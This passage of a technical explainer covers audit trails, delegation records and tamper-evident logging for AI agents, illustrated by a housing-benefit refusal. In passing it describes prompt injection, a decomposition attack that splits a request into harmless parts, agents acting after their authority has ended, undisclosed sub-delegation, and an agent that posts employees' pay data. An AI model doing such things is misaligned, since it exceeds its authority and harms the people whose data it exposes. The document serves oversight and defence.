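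Standards for agents were less advanced in 2026 than the standards they build on. The American standards institute NIST was working from a concept paper by its cybersecurity centre on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to limit prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. At the IETF, RFC 8693 was a published standard, but Dick Hardt's AAuth protocol was still a draft. AAuth adds a "mission" that represents the purpose of a task, though Bucci and colleagues note that it does not yet support narrowing authority from step to step. The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on agent identity in 2025, and AuthZEN 1.0, a specification developed there, standardises how software checks whether an action is permitted. None of these is a complete, settled standard for recording a delegation chain, and the DIF document is only an editor's draft.

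### Why logs alone cannot identify the delegation

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that detailed logs and traces cannot in general show which delegation an action belonged to. The office therefore cannot rely on its existing records to avoid introducing new tokens. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the proof.

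In one example, an agent works on two delegations at once and leaves six events in two traces. It uses the file store Drive, the chat service Slack and the wiki Confluence.

| Event | Action | Trace | One possible assignment | Another possible assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
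| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

The first assignment follows the traces. In the second, delegation 1 is a request to read a file and some messages and post a summary, and delegation 2 is a request to write a document from a file and a wiki page. Both assignments are plausible, and the log would be the same under either.

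The last column differs from the original example, which contains a mistake. Mishra and Sharad compare sorting the events by trace with sorting them by tool, which assigns every Drive event to delegation 1. In their example, all the Drive events are in trace A and the others are in trace B, so both methods give the same answer. The mistake does not affect their general proof.

In the proof, *E* is the set of events, *C* the links showing which event caused which, and *a* the details of each event, such as its time and tool. *M* is the assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging records the first three and leaves out the fourth:

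*F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *M*) = (*E*, *C*, *a*)

Take any log with at least two events and two delegations. Give some of the events to delegation 1 and the rest to delegation 2, and call this assignment *M*. Then divide them differently and call the result *M*′. Since *F* leaves out the assignment, both produce the same log:

*F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *M*) = *F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *M*′)

Nobody can therefore tell from the log which event belongs to which delegation. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 2<sup>6</sup> − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation gets at least one event, and the log is consistent with all of them.

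The proof is short because it relies mainly on a strong assumption, that nothing in the log depends on the delegation. Real logs often contain clues about which delegation an action belongs to. If delegation 1 did not permit the use of Slack, an investigator who had its terms could rule out the second assignment, unless the agent had broken those terms. In the housing case, the applicant's number connects the payroll query to one person's file.

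But that number would not help if agent B had also been carrying out an annual review for the same applicant, and January was the correct month for that review. The January query would then be an error under only one of the two delegations, so no one could tell whether it was an error unless the log identified the delegation it was made under.

### What the record needs

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a system whose records can answer this question:

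1. Every event carries an identifier for the delegation, which stays the same for as long as the delegation lasts.
2. The record keeps authority separate from cause and effect, so a delegation can cover several traces and a trace can include several delegations.
3. When a delegation leads to another, the record links the two, and an investigator can retrieve the first with everything that followed from it.
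4. Different tools describe actions and resources in common terms, so that one search can cover all of them.

A session number, which many systems already attach to events, does not meet these requirements. If agent B runs on its supplier's computers, it has a different session from agent A. If the payroll database fails to respond and agent B tries again, the second attempt may get another number. And if agent B passes part of the task to agent C, a session number does not show that agent C's authority came from agent B. The investigator would have to use the sessions' times and users to guess which ones belong together.

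A session number can serve as a delegation ID only if the system controls who may create it, ties it to a principal whose identity has been checked, and links it to the delegation it came from. Mishra and Sharad give this job to a gateway, software that sits between the agents and their tools. If a tool call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as "unknown". Without such an entry, an investigator could not tell an action that nobody had delegated from one whose delegation the software had failed to log.

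### How well investigators could guess

Mishra and Sharad also tested how much ambiguity remains when delegations are inferred from a log. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with three kinds of task, and tried to sort the events into delegations in three ways. The first used only traces, or session and task numbers where traces were missing. The second grouped events that were close together in time. The third combined traces and sessions with the time, user, agent and tool. The table shows the median number of groupings that fitted the log, so 1 would mean no ambiguity.

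| Simulated task | Traces | Time | Combination | Unconnected pieces in a typical delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches in several tools | 1 | 169 | 1,543 | 35 |
| Several agents that delegate to each other | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 | 1 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 1 | 130 | 1,107 | 55 |

Sorting by trace missed most of the evidence, although it looks best in this table. For the parallel searches, the typical delegation had 35 pieces with no causal link between them, and sorting by trace found only 6% of its events. For repeated attempts, it found 4%. It found all the events in the typical multi-agent delegation, but only because the simulation happened to give each of those delegations a single connected trace.

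Grouping by time and the combined method both found 100% of the events in the typical delegation. At the lower end, grouping by time did worse than the combined method. For one delegation in twenty, it found at most 79% of the events in the parallel searches and at most 68% in the repeated attempts. These figures come from the results table. The paper's text differs from the table, as it attributes the 10,856 to traces and the 79% to the combined method.

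The score for finding every event also does not penalise a method for including events from other delegations, so a method that grouped the entire log together would score 100%. The evaluation does not report how many events each method wrongly included, which an appeal body would need to know before blaming anyone.

The proposed system's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the gateway's own records served as the correct answers and the score covered only events the gateway had recorded. The simulation set the gateway to record about 80% of tool calls. The test shows how unreliable guessing can be under these conditions, but not how well the gateway would perform in a housing office.

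A smaller test with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events, is more useful for estimating the overhead. The extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, an investigator's query needed 1 to 3 steps with these fields and 5 to 14 without them. They expect the overhead to rise in a large system.

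### Shared credentials and false identifiers

If agents A and B both log in to the payroll database as "housing-service", the database records only that name. The office might tell them apart by comparing the database's timestamps with the agents' own logs, but that would be another guess. Banning agents from passing on authority can make this worse because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, a delegate that cannot hand over a limited part of its authority may share its whole login instead.

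An agent might also attach an identifier from somebody else's delegation to its own action. To prevent this, Mishra and Sharad have the gateway create the identifiers and treat anything an agent supplies as an unverified hint. The system flags any identifier that appears with two different principals. These measures don't work when an agent bypasses the gateway to reach a tool. A complete list of the office's tools would at least show which ones had produced no records during the task, though those tools may not have been used.

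A dishonest employee could try to hide a large task by dividing it up. In one example, an insider gives an agent ten delegations to read one confidential document each, and an eleventh to send the contents outside the organisation. Each delegation looks minor on its own. To connect them, an investigator has to search by the person who originated all eleven, so each record must identify that person even when another agent gave the immediate instruction.

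### Authority that ended before the action

Suppose the applicant withdraws the application at 10:03 on 20 March. Agent B, whose first query failed, tries again at 10:04 with a token valid until 10:05. The signature is genuine and the query is within the limits, so the database releases the income figure even though there is no longer a reason to read it.

The DIF threat model is mainly about this gap between checking authority and using it. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for failures like the one in the housing example, where valid credentials still authorise actions after their purpose has ended. Short expiry times reduce the risk unless software renews the token automatically. Renewal confirms that the agent may still log in, but it may happen without anyone checking whether the housing application is still open.

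They therefore want systems to check authority at the moment of each action. The check would cover the delegation chain, the current permission, the purpose of the task and whether the person the agent acts for can still direct or stop it. They define five states for that person: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. For example, an agent managing the finances of someone with dementia would stop accepting new instructions once the person was impaired and would follow wishes they had expressed earlier.

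This proposal addresses a real problem but would be difficult to carry out. Software would have to infer a person's condition from signals such as their responses and changes in their behaviour. It could mistake a holiday or a new habit for illness, and the monitoring would be intrusive. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that the law has yet to settle who should make this judgement. The housing office has an easier task because the agents act for the office. If the caseworker falls ill, the office keeps its authority and can look in its register for a colleague with the same power.

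Bucci and colleagues would have a system refuse an action if it cannot confirm that authority still exists, unless someone has justified an exception in advance, as for an emergency. If an agent handling a housing benefit application refuses to read payroll data for this reason, it should pass the case to a person rather than refuse the application, because the applicant would then suffer for a fault in the office's computers. The log should contain the result and time of the check, since an entry reading "token valid" would look the same before and after the applicant withdrew permission.

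### Delegation across organisations

If agent B belongs to a supplier, it may pass the payroll query to agent C at a third company. The housing office's log would then end at agent B. Bucci and colleagues call agent C a "shadow delegate" if nobody gave agent B permission to involve it. This can matter even if agent C stays within agent B's authority, because the office may have promised applicants that only certain companies would see their income.

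A name such as "Agent C" may identify one program at the third company but mean nothing to the housing office. The program may also have stopped running within seconds and kept no records. To make the chain traceable, each organisation would have to sign a statement of what authority it received and what it passed on, and keep the statement for as long as applicants can appeal. Capability tokens can carry much of this information with the request, but the office also needs a contract that requires suppliers to answer its questions.

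A complete chain may still mislead if the organisations use the same term to mean different things. The housing office might use "monthly income" to mean income in the month before the application, while the supplier uses it to mean income in the latest month on file. Every signature would be valid and the words would match at every step, but the meaning would have changed between agent A and agent B.

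### A valid chain behind an action nobody wanted

In Mishra and Sharad's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay, and posts a detailed breakdown in a chat channel with a wide audience. All four actions belong to the same delegation. The record would make it easy to find them and to see that the agent had moved on to a new kind of data without further approval. It would not show whether the cause was a badly worded request, a mistake by the model or a hidden instruction in one of the files.

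People can object to an action even when each person or program involved had valid access. Bucci and colleagues describe how a human and an agent wrote a proposal for an IETF standard and submitted it through an open page on GitHub. The access record showed a legitimate contributor. The working group that would have had to deal with the proposal had not authorised it, but no part of the system checked for that authorisation.

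Harm can also come from combining permitted actions. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking parts which together break an organisation's security rules. It succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. A housing agent might be allowed to read an applicant's address for one task and an anonymous list of domestic violence cases for another. If the list included street names, the agent could identify someone by comparing the two. The agent would have stayed within the limits of each delegation, so to catch this an auditor would have to examine what it could learn from both together.

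## Joining events from several systems into one audit trail

The events of the housing case are recorded in four places: the caseworker's software, agent A's log, the log kept by agent B's supplier, and the payroll database. An investigator can join them only if all four record certain facts in matching ways.

### The fields of one event

Seven fields cover most of what a later reader needs. Agent B's payroll query would fill them like this:

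| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Puts events in order |
| Actor | Agent B | Identifies who or what acted |
| Action | Read | Distinguishes reading from changing or sending |
| Object | Payroll entry, applicant 4471, January 2026 | Identifies exactly what the action affected |
| Result | €1,900 | Shows what came back, including an error or refusal |
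| Parent event | Agent A's request for the income | Shows what led to the action |
| Delegation identifier | D2 | Shows under whose authority it took place |

The object field needs the most care, because "payroll database" alone leaves out the month. The last two fields are easy to confuse, since agent A's request both caused the query and passed on the authority for it. But Mishra and Sharad proved that an ordinary trace does not reveal the delegation, so the office has to record it separately.

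### Linking events with traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. It records work as spans. A span describes one operation and contains a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. All the spans in one trace share a trace identifier, so software can arrange them as a tree even if they arrive out of order:

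```
trace 7c41
└── a1  invoke agent A                 10:02:05–10:02:21
    ├── a2  model call: ask for income 10:02:06–10:02:11
    ├── a3  invoke agent B             10:02:11–10:02:17
    │   └── b1  payroll query          10:02:14–10:02:15
    └── a4  model call: recommend      10:02:17–10:02:21
```

The link between a3 and b1 crosses from one organisation to another. When agent A calls agent B, its software sends the identifiers 7c41 and a3 with the request, and agent B's software records a3 as the parent of its own span. If the supplier's software ignores them, the payroll query starts a new trace, and an investigator has to match the two traces by time and applicant number. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent record the call and the called agent record its own work under its own name. Otherwise agent A might appear to have queried the payroll database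 itself.

The caseworker's approval comes eight minutes later from a different program, so it would normally start a separate trace. In OpenTelemetry, a span can link to a span in another trace, but a developer has to write the code that adds the link.

Tools also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name and version, the conversation, the model that the software requested and the model that answered. The two models can differ when a provider switches a general model name to a new version. The text of instructions and messages is optional, so a trace could follow the conventions and still omit the message in which agent B reported €1,900 without a month.

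The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) had found no public timetable for a stable version. Greptime also lists changes that affect searches of old records. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for only the new name would miss earlier events.

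### Following the data with PROV

A trace shows which operation led to which, but not necessarily what data each one relied on. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes this using three categories: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which use or produce data; and agents, which are responsible for activities. An agent in PROV can be a person, so the term covers the caseworker as well as agents A and B.

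Named relations connect them. In the housing case, part of the record might look like this:

```
refusal               wasGeneratedBy     caseworker's review
caseworker's review   wasAssociatedWith  caseworker 17
caseworker's review   used               recommendation
recommendation        wasGeneratedBy     agent A's assessment
agent A's assessment  used               income figure, application form
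income figure         wasGeneratedBy     agent B's lookup
agent B's lookup      used               January payroll entry,

agent B's instructions
```

An investigator can follow these links from the refusal back to the January payroll entry, or in the other direction. If the fault is in agent B's instructions, the office can list every refusal that depended on a lookup with the same instructions, and so find other applicants who may have lost money.

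PROV predates today's AI agents and has no standard terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds AI agents as a type of PROV agent, and adds terms for tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. A developer marks each tool with one line of code, and the software automatically records the tool's inputs and outputs. A second piece of software records the model's inputs, outputs and settings, such as temperature.

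Souza and colleagues developed this for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice influences the next, so one bad decision could affect the rest of the part. Their example queries trace a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to the later layers. They call the evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live connection to its sensors was still under development.

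The relation "used" shows only that the software gave agent A both the income figure and the application form, not which of them influenced the recommendation. To determine that, the investigator still needs an experiment such as the income test.

### The trail for the housing case

Together, the records from the four places could produce this trail. "Register" means the caseworker acted under the office's own register of delegations. D1 is the delegation to agent A, and D2 is the one agent A passed to agent B.

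| No. | Time | Actor | Action and object | Result | Parent | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Caseworker 17 | Gives application 4471 to agent A | Agent A starts | None | Register |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Agent A | Asks agent B for monthly income | €1,900, no month | 1 | D1 |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Agent B | Reads payroll entry for January | €1,900, January | 2 | D2, from D1 |
| 4 | 10:02:21 | Agent A | Recommends refusal | Recommendation saved | 1 | D1 |
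| 5 | 10:09:40 | Caseworker 17 | Opens recommendation | Summary shown, payroll reply not opened | 4 | Register |
| 6 | 10:10:20 | Caseworker 17 | Approves refusal | Refusal issued | 5 | Register |

Rows 2 and 3 come from different organisations, so someone can notice the missing month only by comparing them. The trail also needs a link to the rule for which month counts.

### What commonly goes missing

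Three seconds pass between rows 2 and 3. Suppose that agent B used them to ask for February, received an empty reply because the employer had filed late, and then tried January. If the log keeps only successful queries, the trail would look exactly like the one above. Other gaps can be equally misleading:

| Missing event | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Retry: the empty reply for February | Agent B never looked for the right month |
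| Blocked attempt: a refused query about another applicant | Agent B stayed within its limits |
| Fallback: a smaller model took over during a fault | The usual model wrote the recommendation |
| Approval: a second caseworker's signature | Only one person checked the case |
| Handover: agent B passed the query to agent C | No third company saw the applicant's income |
| Sampled-out event: the monitoring system discarded the trace | The agents played no part in the decision |

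Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases. The code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, suggests how this happens. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, found that ZeroClaw has a central interface for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypass it and write log messages directly. Three parts of the program limit how often an action may run, and each records refusals in a different format, so a search for one format would miss attempts that the other two had blocked. Only one of the 17 files that refer to human approval is in the module meant for it. ZeroClaw had no structured audit trail of its actions. These findings cover only one framework, and the file counts are approximate because Yu made them by searching for patterns in the code.

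Monitoring systems often save money by deliberately keeping only a sample of traces, which does little harm when an engineer wants to know the average response time. But if a system keeps one trace in ten, nine out of ten appeals would have no trace to consult. Keeping every refusal is difficult if the system decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends providing at that point for sampling include the operation, the model and the server, and none of them can show how the application will end. In this case, the system would have to wait more than eight minutes for the caseworker's approval before deciding, or keep every trace.

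### When nothing is in the log

If the trail contains no February query, either agent B did not make one or the software did not record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, though they regard the problem as unsolved. In the housing case, agent B's software could write "lookup started" before the first query and "lookup ended, 2 queries" after the last.

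If both the start and end markers are present but the log contains only one query, an entry is missing. If the count matches, the investigator has fairly good evidence that nothing else happened during the lookup. A start marker without an end marker points to a crash or a lost entry. If both markers are missing, the investigator can't tell whether the step was skipped or its entries were lost, so the software should also record the steps it skips, for example "second approval: not required".

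A span contains a start time, but it is not a reliable record that an operation started, because the software usually sends it only when the operation ends. A crash before then can leave no trace of the operation. Yu's sample code for an audit trail avoids this by writing a separate entry before each action. But when an action fails, the sample leaves the error entry's session number and time at their default values, which could make it hard for an investigator to match the failure to its start.

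### Measuring what a record contains

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record covers what an agent did. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive, averaged over the actions that do appear:

coverage = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions

fidelity = average of (required fields recorded ÷ required fields) over the recorded actions

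Suppose the version of the housing case with the February query has ten relevant actions, and each needs five fields: time, actor, action, object and result.

| Actions | Fields recorded | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the application to agent A; recommendation; writing the letter; sending it | All five | 5/5 |
| Agent A's request; agent B's reply | Time, actor, action | 3/5 |
| January query; caseworker's approval | Time, action | 2/5 |
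| February query; opening the recommendation | None | Not included |

Eight of the ten actions appear, so coverage is 80%. Fidelity is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 8, or 75%.

The office has to report both fidelity and coverage, because it could raise fidelity by making the record worse. Deleting the entries for the January query and the approval would raise fidelity to 87% but reduce coverage to 60%. The average also treats every field as equally important, so a fidelity of 75% hides the fact that the missing quarter includes the month of the query and the name of the person who approved the refusal.

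Coverage is also hard to calculate in practice, because someone has to know which actions are missing from the record. An office can do this in a trial run where it knows every step, but seldom for a real application eight months later. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what score is good enough.

### How one missing field can make a rule impossible to check

Suppose the office requires a caseworker to approve every refusal before the letter goes out. In the example above, the log shows when the approval was given but not who gave it. It could have been a caseworker or a program using a shared login. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the office followed the rule, and more log entries would not help unless they identified the approver.

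Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let *π* be a rule, *L* the record and *f* a field that the rule requires. If *f* is missing from the record of every step that could help decide the rule, then

*π*(*L*) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the record cannot settle the question. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it has a useful consequence. The office should list the fields that each rule needs before it starts using the agents.

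The result is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions, because Nian and colleagues' proof treats a rule as checkable only when every required field survives. Proving compliance does take evidence for every condition, but one failed condition is enough to prove a breach. If the letter went out at 10:09 and the approval came at 10:10, the office broke the rule no matter who gave the approval.

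Joining records can sometimes supply the missing field. If the office's login system shows that caseworker 17 was the only person using that workstation at 10:10:20, the auditor may be able to identify the approver.

### Whether existing monitoring tools are enough

Monitoring software has improved, so an office that already pays for it may wonder why it needs anything more. According to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, Honeycomb can now show the work of several agents, including handovers, across several traces in a single view. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that in October Anthropic began a public test of a feature that sends traces from its Claude platform to customers' existing tools. OpenTelemetry also accepts additional fields, so an office could itself add a delegation identifier and the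 approver's name.

Nian and colleagues argue that monitoring is not enough, because a dashboard can show prompts and tool names while omitting approvals, the type of data involved and the caller's identity. In their comparison, monitoring tools do nothing to establish responsibility or protect the evidence. That assessment relies on a 2024 survey of 17 tools, so it may be out of date, and Nian and colleagues developed some of the alternatives they recommend. But TinyFish, a web-agent company, similarly says that OpenTelemetry's newer fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits.

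The tools can collect and display the events well enough that building a separate system for that would be a waste, but their usual settings are unsuitable. The office would have to switch on the recording of content, add the fields its rules need, keep the records until the time for appeals has passed and protect them against alteration. It would also have to switch off sampling for decisions about applicants, because although an engineer can work without one trace in a hundred, an applicant whose trace is missing cannot use the others instead.

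### Clocks and formats

If agent B's clock is five seconds slow, its payroll query appears at 10:02:09, two seconds before agent A's request. The parent field still gives the correct order. An investigator can also estimate the difference if both sides recorded when the request and the reply left and arrived:

| Step | Agent A's clock | Agent B's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Request leaves A, arrives at B | 10:02:11 | 10:02:07 |
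| Reply leaves B, arrives at A | 10:02:17 | 10:02:11 |

Agent B's clock appears to be 4 seconds behind when measured from the outgoing message and 6 seconds behind when measured from the reply. If both messages took equally long, the best estimate is the average, 5 seconds. Even if they did not, the true difference is between 4 and 6 seconds, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent.

Clock errors matter most when a rule compares times from two computers. The caseworker's 40 seconds were measured on one clock, so a constant error cancels out. But if an applicant withdraws at 10:03:00 by the office's clock and agent B queries the database at 10:03:02 by its own, an error of a few seconds could change who is found at fault.

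Incompatible formats take more work to handle. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) compares two competing ways of describing an agent's steps, and warns that the wrong choice can leave out the details needed when an agent misbehaves. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls fragmentation into incompatible frameworks and proprietary protocols the most consequential systemic risk facing AI agents. That seems exaggerated, but OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that connecting each new framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

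An office that converts a supplier's records into its own format should keep the originals and note which version of the format they use. Conversion can drop a field that nobody considered important, such as the month, or blur the meaning of a result. For example, "success" in the payroll database's log means that the query ran, not that it returned the right income.

### Who assembles the trail

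When several companies each hold part of the trail, the housing office is the natural choice to assemble it, because it made the decision that the applicant appeals against. Its contracts should require suppliers to keep their records, hand them over, and store the office's trace and delegation identifiers with every event.

The office could have suppliers send their records as each case proceeds, or leave the records with them until someone appeals. Sending them immediately protects the records if a supplier deletes its logs or goes out of business, but it puts more personal data in one place. If the records stay with the suppliers, the office holds less data but depends more on their cooperation. Nian and colleagues list a third possibility as an open problem, in which the companies would reach a joint verdict from their partial traces without any of them holding the whole record.

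A supplier whose agent caused the error has an interest in what the audit trail shows. The office can depend less on the supplier by recording both ends of every handover. Agent A's and agent B's logs would each contain A's request and B's reply, and the payroll database would log the query separately. If the supplier's log later showed that agent B had returned "€1,900, January", the office could compare that with the reply recorded in agent A's log.

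## Protecting the audit trail against alteration and omission

Recording both ends of a handover helps only if neither side can change its copy unnoticed. Before the appeal in month eight, the office's staff, agent B's supplier or someone who breaks into their computers could alter or remove an entry.

Most protection aims to make alterations and omissions detectable, because preventing them is much harder. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) considers a log on a computer that an attacker may later take over. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, points out that cryptography cannot stop someone from deleting entries and can only ensure that the deletion is noticed. Detection does not restore the deleted entries, so the office also needs a copy stored elsewhere.

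### Append-only storage

The simplest safeguard is storage that allows new entries but not edits or deletions. It protects against accidents, such as a maintenance program overwriting a month of logs, and against tampering by a caseworker or agent that can add entries but does not administer the storage. Some databases offer this as a setting. Schneier and Kelsey also mention write-once discs and paper, and cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

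*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) objects that the security of write-only devices depends on the devices working correctly. An administrator may also be able to replace the log with an altered copy. An appeal body cannot tell from the file it receives what kind of storage the file came from.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

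*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub> is its hash, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h*<sub>0</sub>. Three entries in the log of agent B's supplier might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
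|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A asks for monthly income | 0000 | 8f3a |
| 2 | Agent B queries payroll for January | 8f3a | 5d21 |
| 3 | Payroll returns €1,900 for January | 5d21 | b94c |

Suppose someone at the supplier changes "January" to "February" in entry 2, so that the payroll database seems to have returned the wrong month. An investigator recomputes the hashes, starting with entry 1. Entry 1 still hashes to 8f3a, but entry 2 now hashes to 27e0 instead of the 5d21 recorded in the log. If the person had replaced that recorded hash too, the mismatch would appear in entry 3, which still contains 5d21.

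This works against somebody who can change only part of the log. The supplier controls all of it and can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, producing a new chain as consistent as the old one. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, even for a million entries. Removing the latest entries takes no recalculation, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry, so that a log without one looks suspicious. For a log that runs for years, somebody outside has to know how many entries it should contain.

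The hash covers the exact characters, so a program that saves the log again with different spacing will break the chain even if the recorded facts stay the same. A mismatch therefore does not prove fraud, and it does not show who made the change or what the entry originally contained.

### Signatures and changing keys

The writer of an entry signs it digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the supplier signs agent B's reply and the office stores it, the office cannot alter the reply unnoticed, and the supplier cannot easily deny having sent it. But the supplier, or an intruder who steals its key, can still sign a new version of the supplier's own log.

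Schneier and Kelsey limit what an intruder can do by changing the key after every entry. Their keys are shared secrets, so only someone who knows the secret can check an entry. A trusted computer elsewhere knows the starting key, *A*<sub>0</sub>. After writing entry *j*, the logging computer calculates the next key and deletes the old one. In simplified form:

*A*<sub>j+1</sub> = *H*(*A*<sub>j</sub>)

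Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can calculate every key from *A*<sub>0</sub>. The method cannot protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the compromised computer writes. It also offers no protection against the housing office if the office keeps *A*<sub>0</sub> itself, so the appeal body could keep it instead.

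Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column below adds the weakness that remains at each level:

| Level | Protection | Who could still change an old entry unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to the log |
| 1 | Append-only storage | Whoever administers the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Whoever can replace the whole log |
| 3 | Digital signatures | Whoever holds the signing key |

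Level 3 of the scale is described as allowing outsiders to verify a log without relying on the system that produced it. Outsiders can check the signatures, but if the housing office both writes the log and holds the signing key, the appeal body still depends on the office's honesty. The scale has no level for evidence that the office does not control.

### Outside timestamps and published checkpoints

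A timestamping service receives a hash, adds the time, signs both and sends them back. The office could send it the hash of the last entry on 20 March. If the office rewrote that day's entries in September, the new chain would end in a different hash, and an honest service would not issue a March timestamp for it. The service receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the applicants.

As with a secret rule, the office could have two versions stamped and choose between them later. To prevent this, it has to publish one hash or deposit it with somebody who will accept only one. The published hash, usually accompanied by the number of entries, is called a checkpoint.

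*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that keeps a hash-chained log for AI agents and can use an outside witness to store these two numbers. The count reveals whether a log has lost its latest entries. Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool, hopes to fund it by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest, but he is right that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording individual AI decisions, includes a similar signed statement that identifies the chain and gives its length, the number and hash of the last entry, and the time.

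*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring such evidence in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. That makes sense for companies that do not trust one another and have no third party they all trust. *Right to History* (2026) objects that keeping the whole audit log on a blockchain is excessive for agents on a single computer, because several machines have to agree on each entry. Publishing only the checkpoints takes much less work, but it would be simpler for the housing office to email a checkpoint to the appeal body every hour.

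The interval between checkpoints matters because no record outside the office yet protects the entries written since the last one. Hourly checkpoints would have protected the January query by about 11:00 on 20 March. Even monthly ones would probably have been enough here, since nobody had a reason to change the entry until the applicant complained. An agent that deletes a customer's files would need more frequent checkpoints, because its operator may know within minutes that the log will be embarrassing.

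### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a checkpoint in a simple chain, an investigator has to work through everything in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. Four entries give this tree:

```
            root
          /      \
       h12        h34
      /   \      /   \
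    h1    h2   h3    h4
    |     |    |     |
    e1    e2   e3    e4
```

The office publishes the root. To prove later that entry 3 is in the log, it supplies the entry together with h4 and h12. The investigator then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 and compare the result with the published root.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

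Crosby and Wallach adapted the well-known Merkle tree to logs whose keeper is not trusted. They estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing was done elsewhere. At seven entries per housing application, even the lower rate is 250 applications a second, so speed should not be an obstacle for the office.

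An applicant could check their own entry this way without seeing anyone else's file. However, h4 is the hash of another entry, perhaps another applicant's, so the office should add a long random number to each entry, as it would to a secret rule, to protect the contents against guessing. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries from a log and prove that nothing else was removed, which is useful where the law requires personal data to be deleted.

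### Proving that a log has only grown

A Merkle tree can also show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and six on Tuesday. Monday's root covers the first four, and Tuesday's root combines it with a hash of the two new entries:

root<sub>Tuesday</sub> = *H*(root<sub>Monday</sub>, h56)

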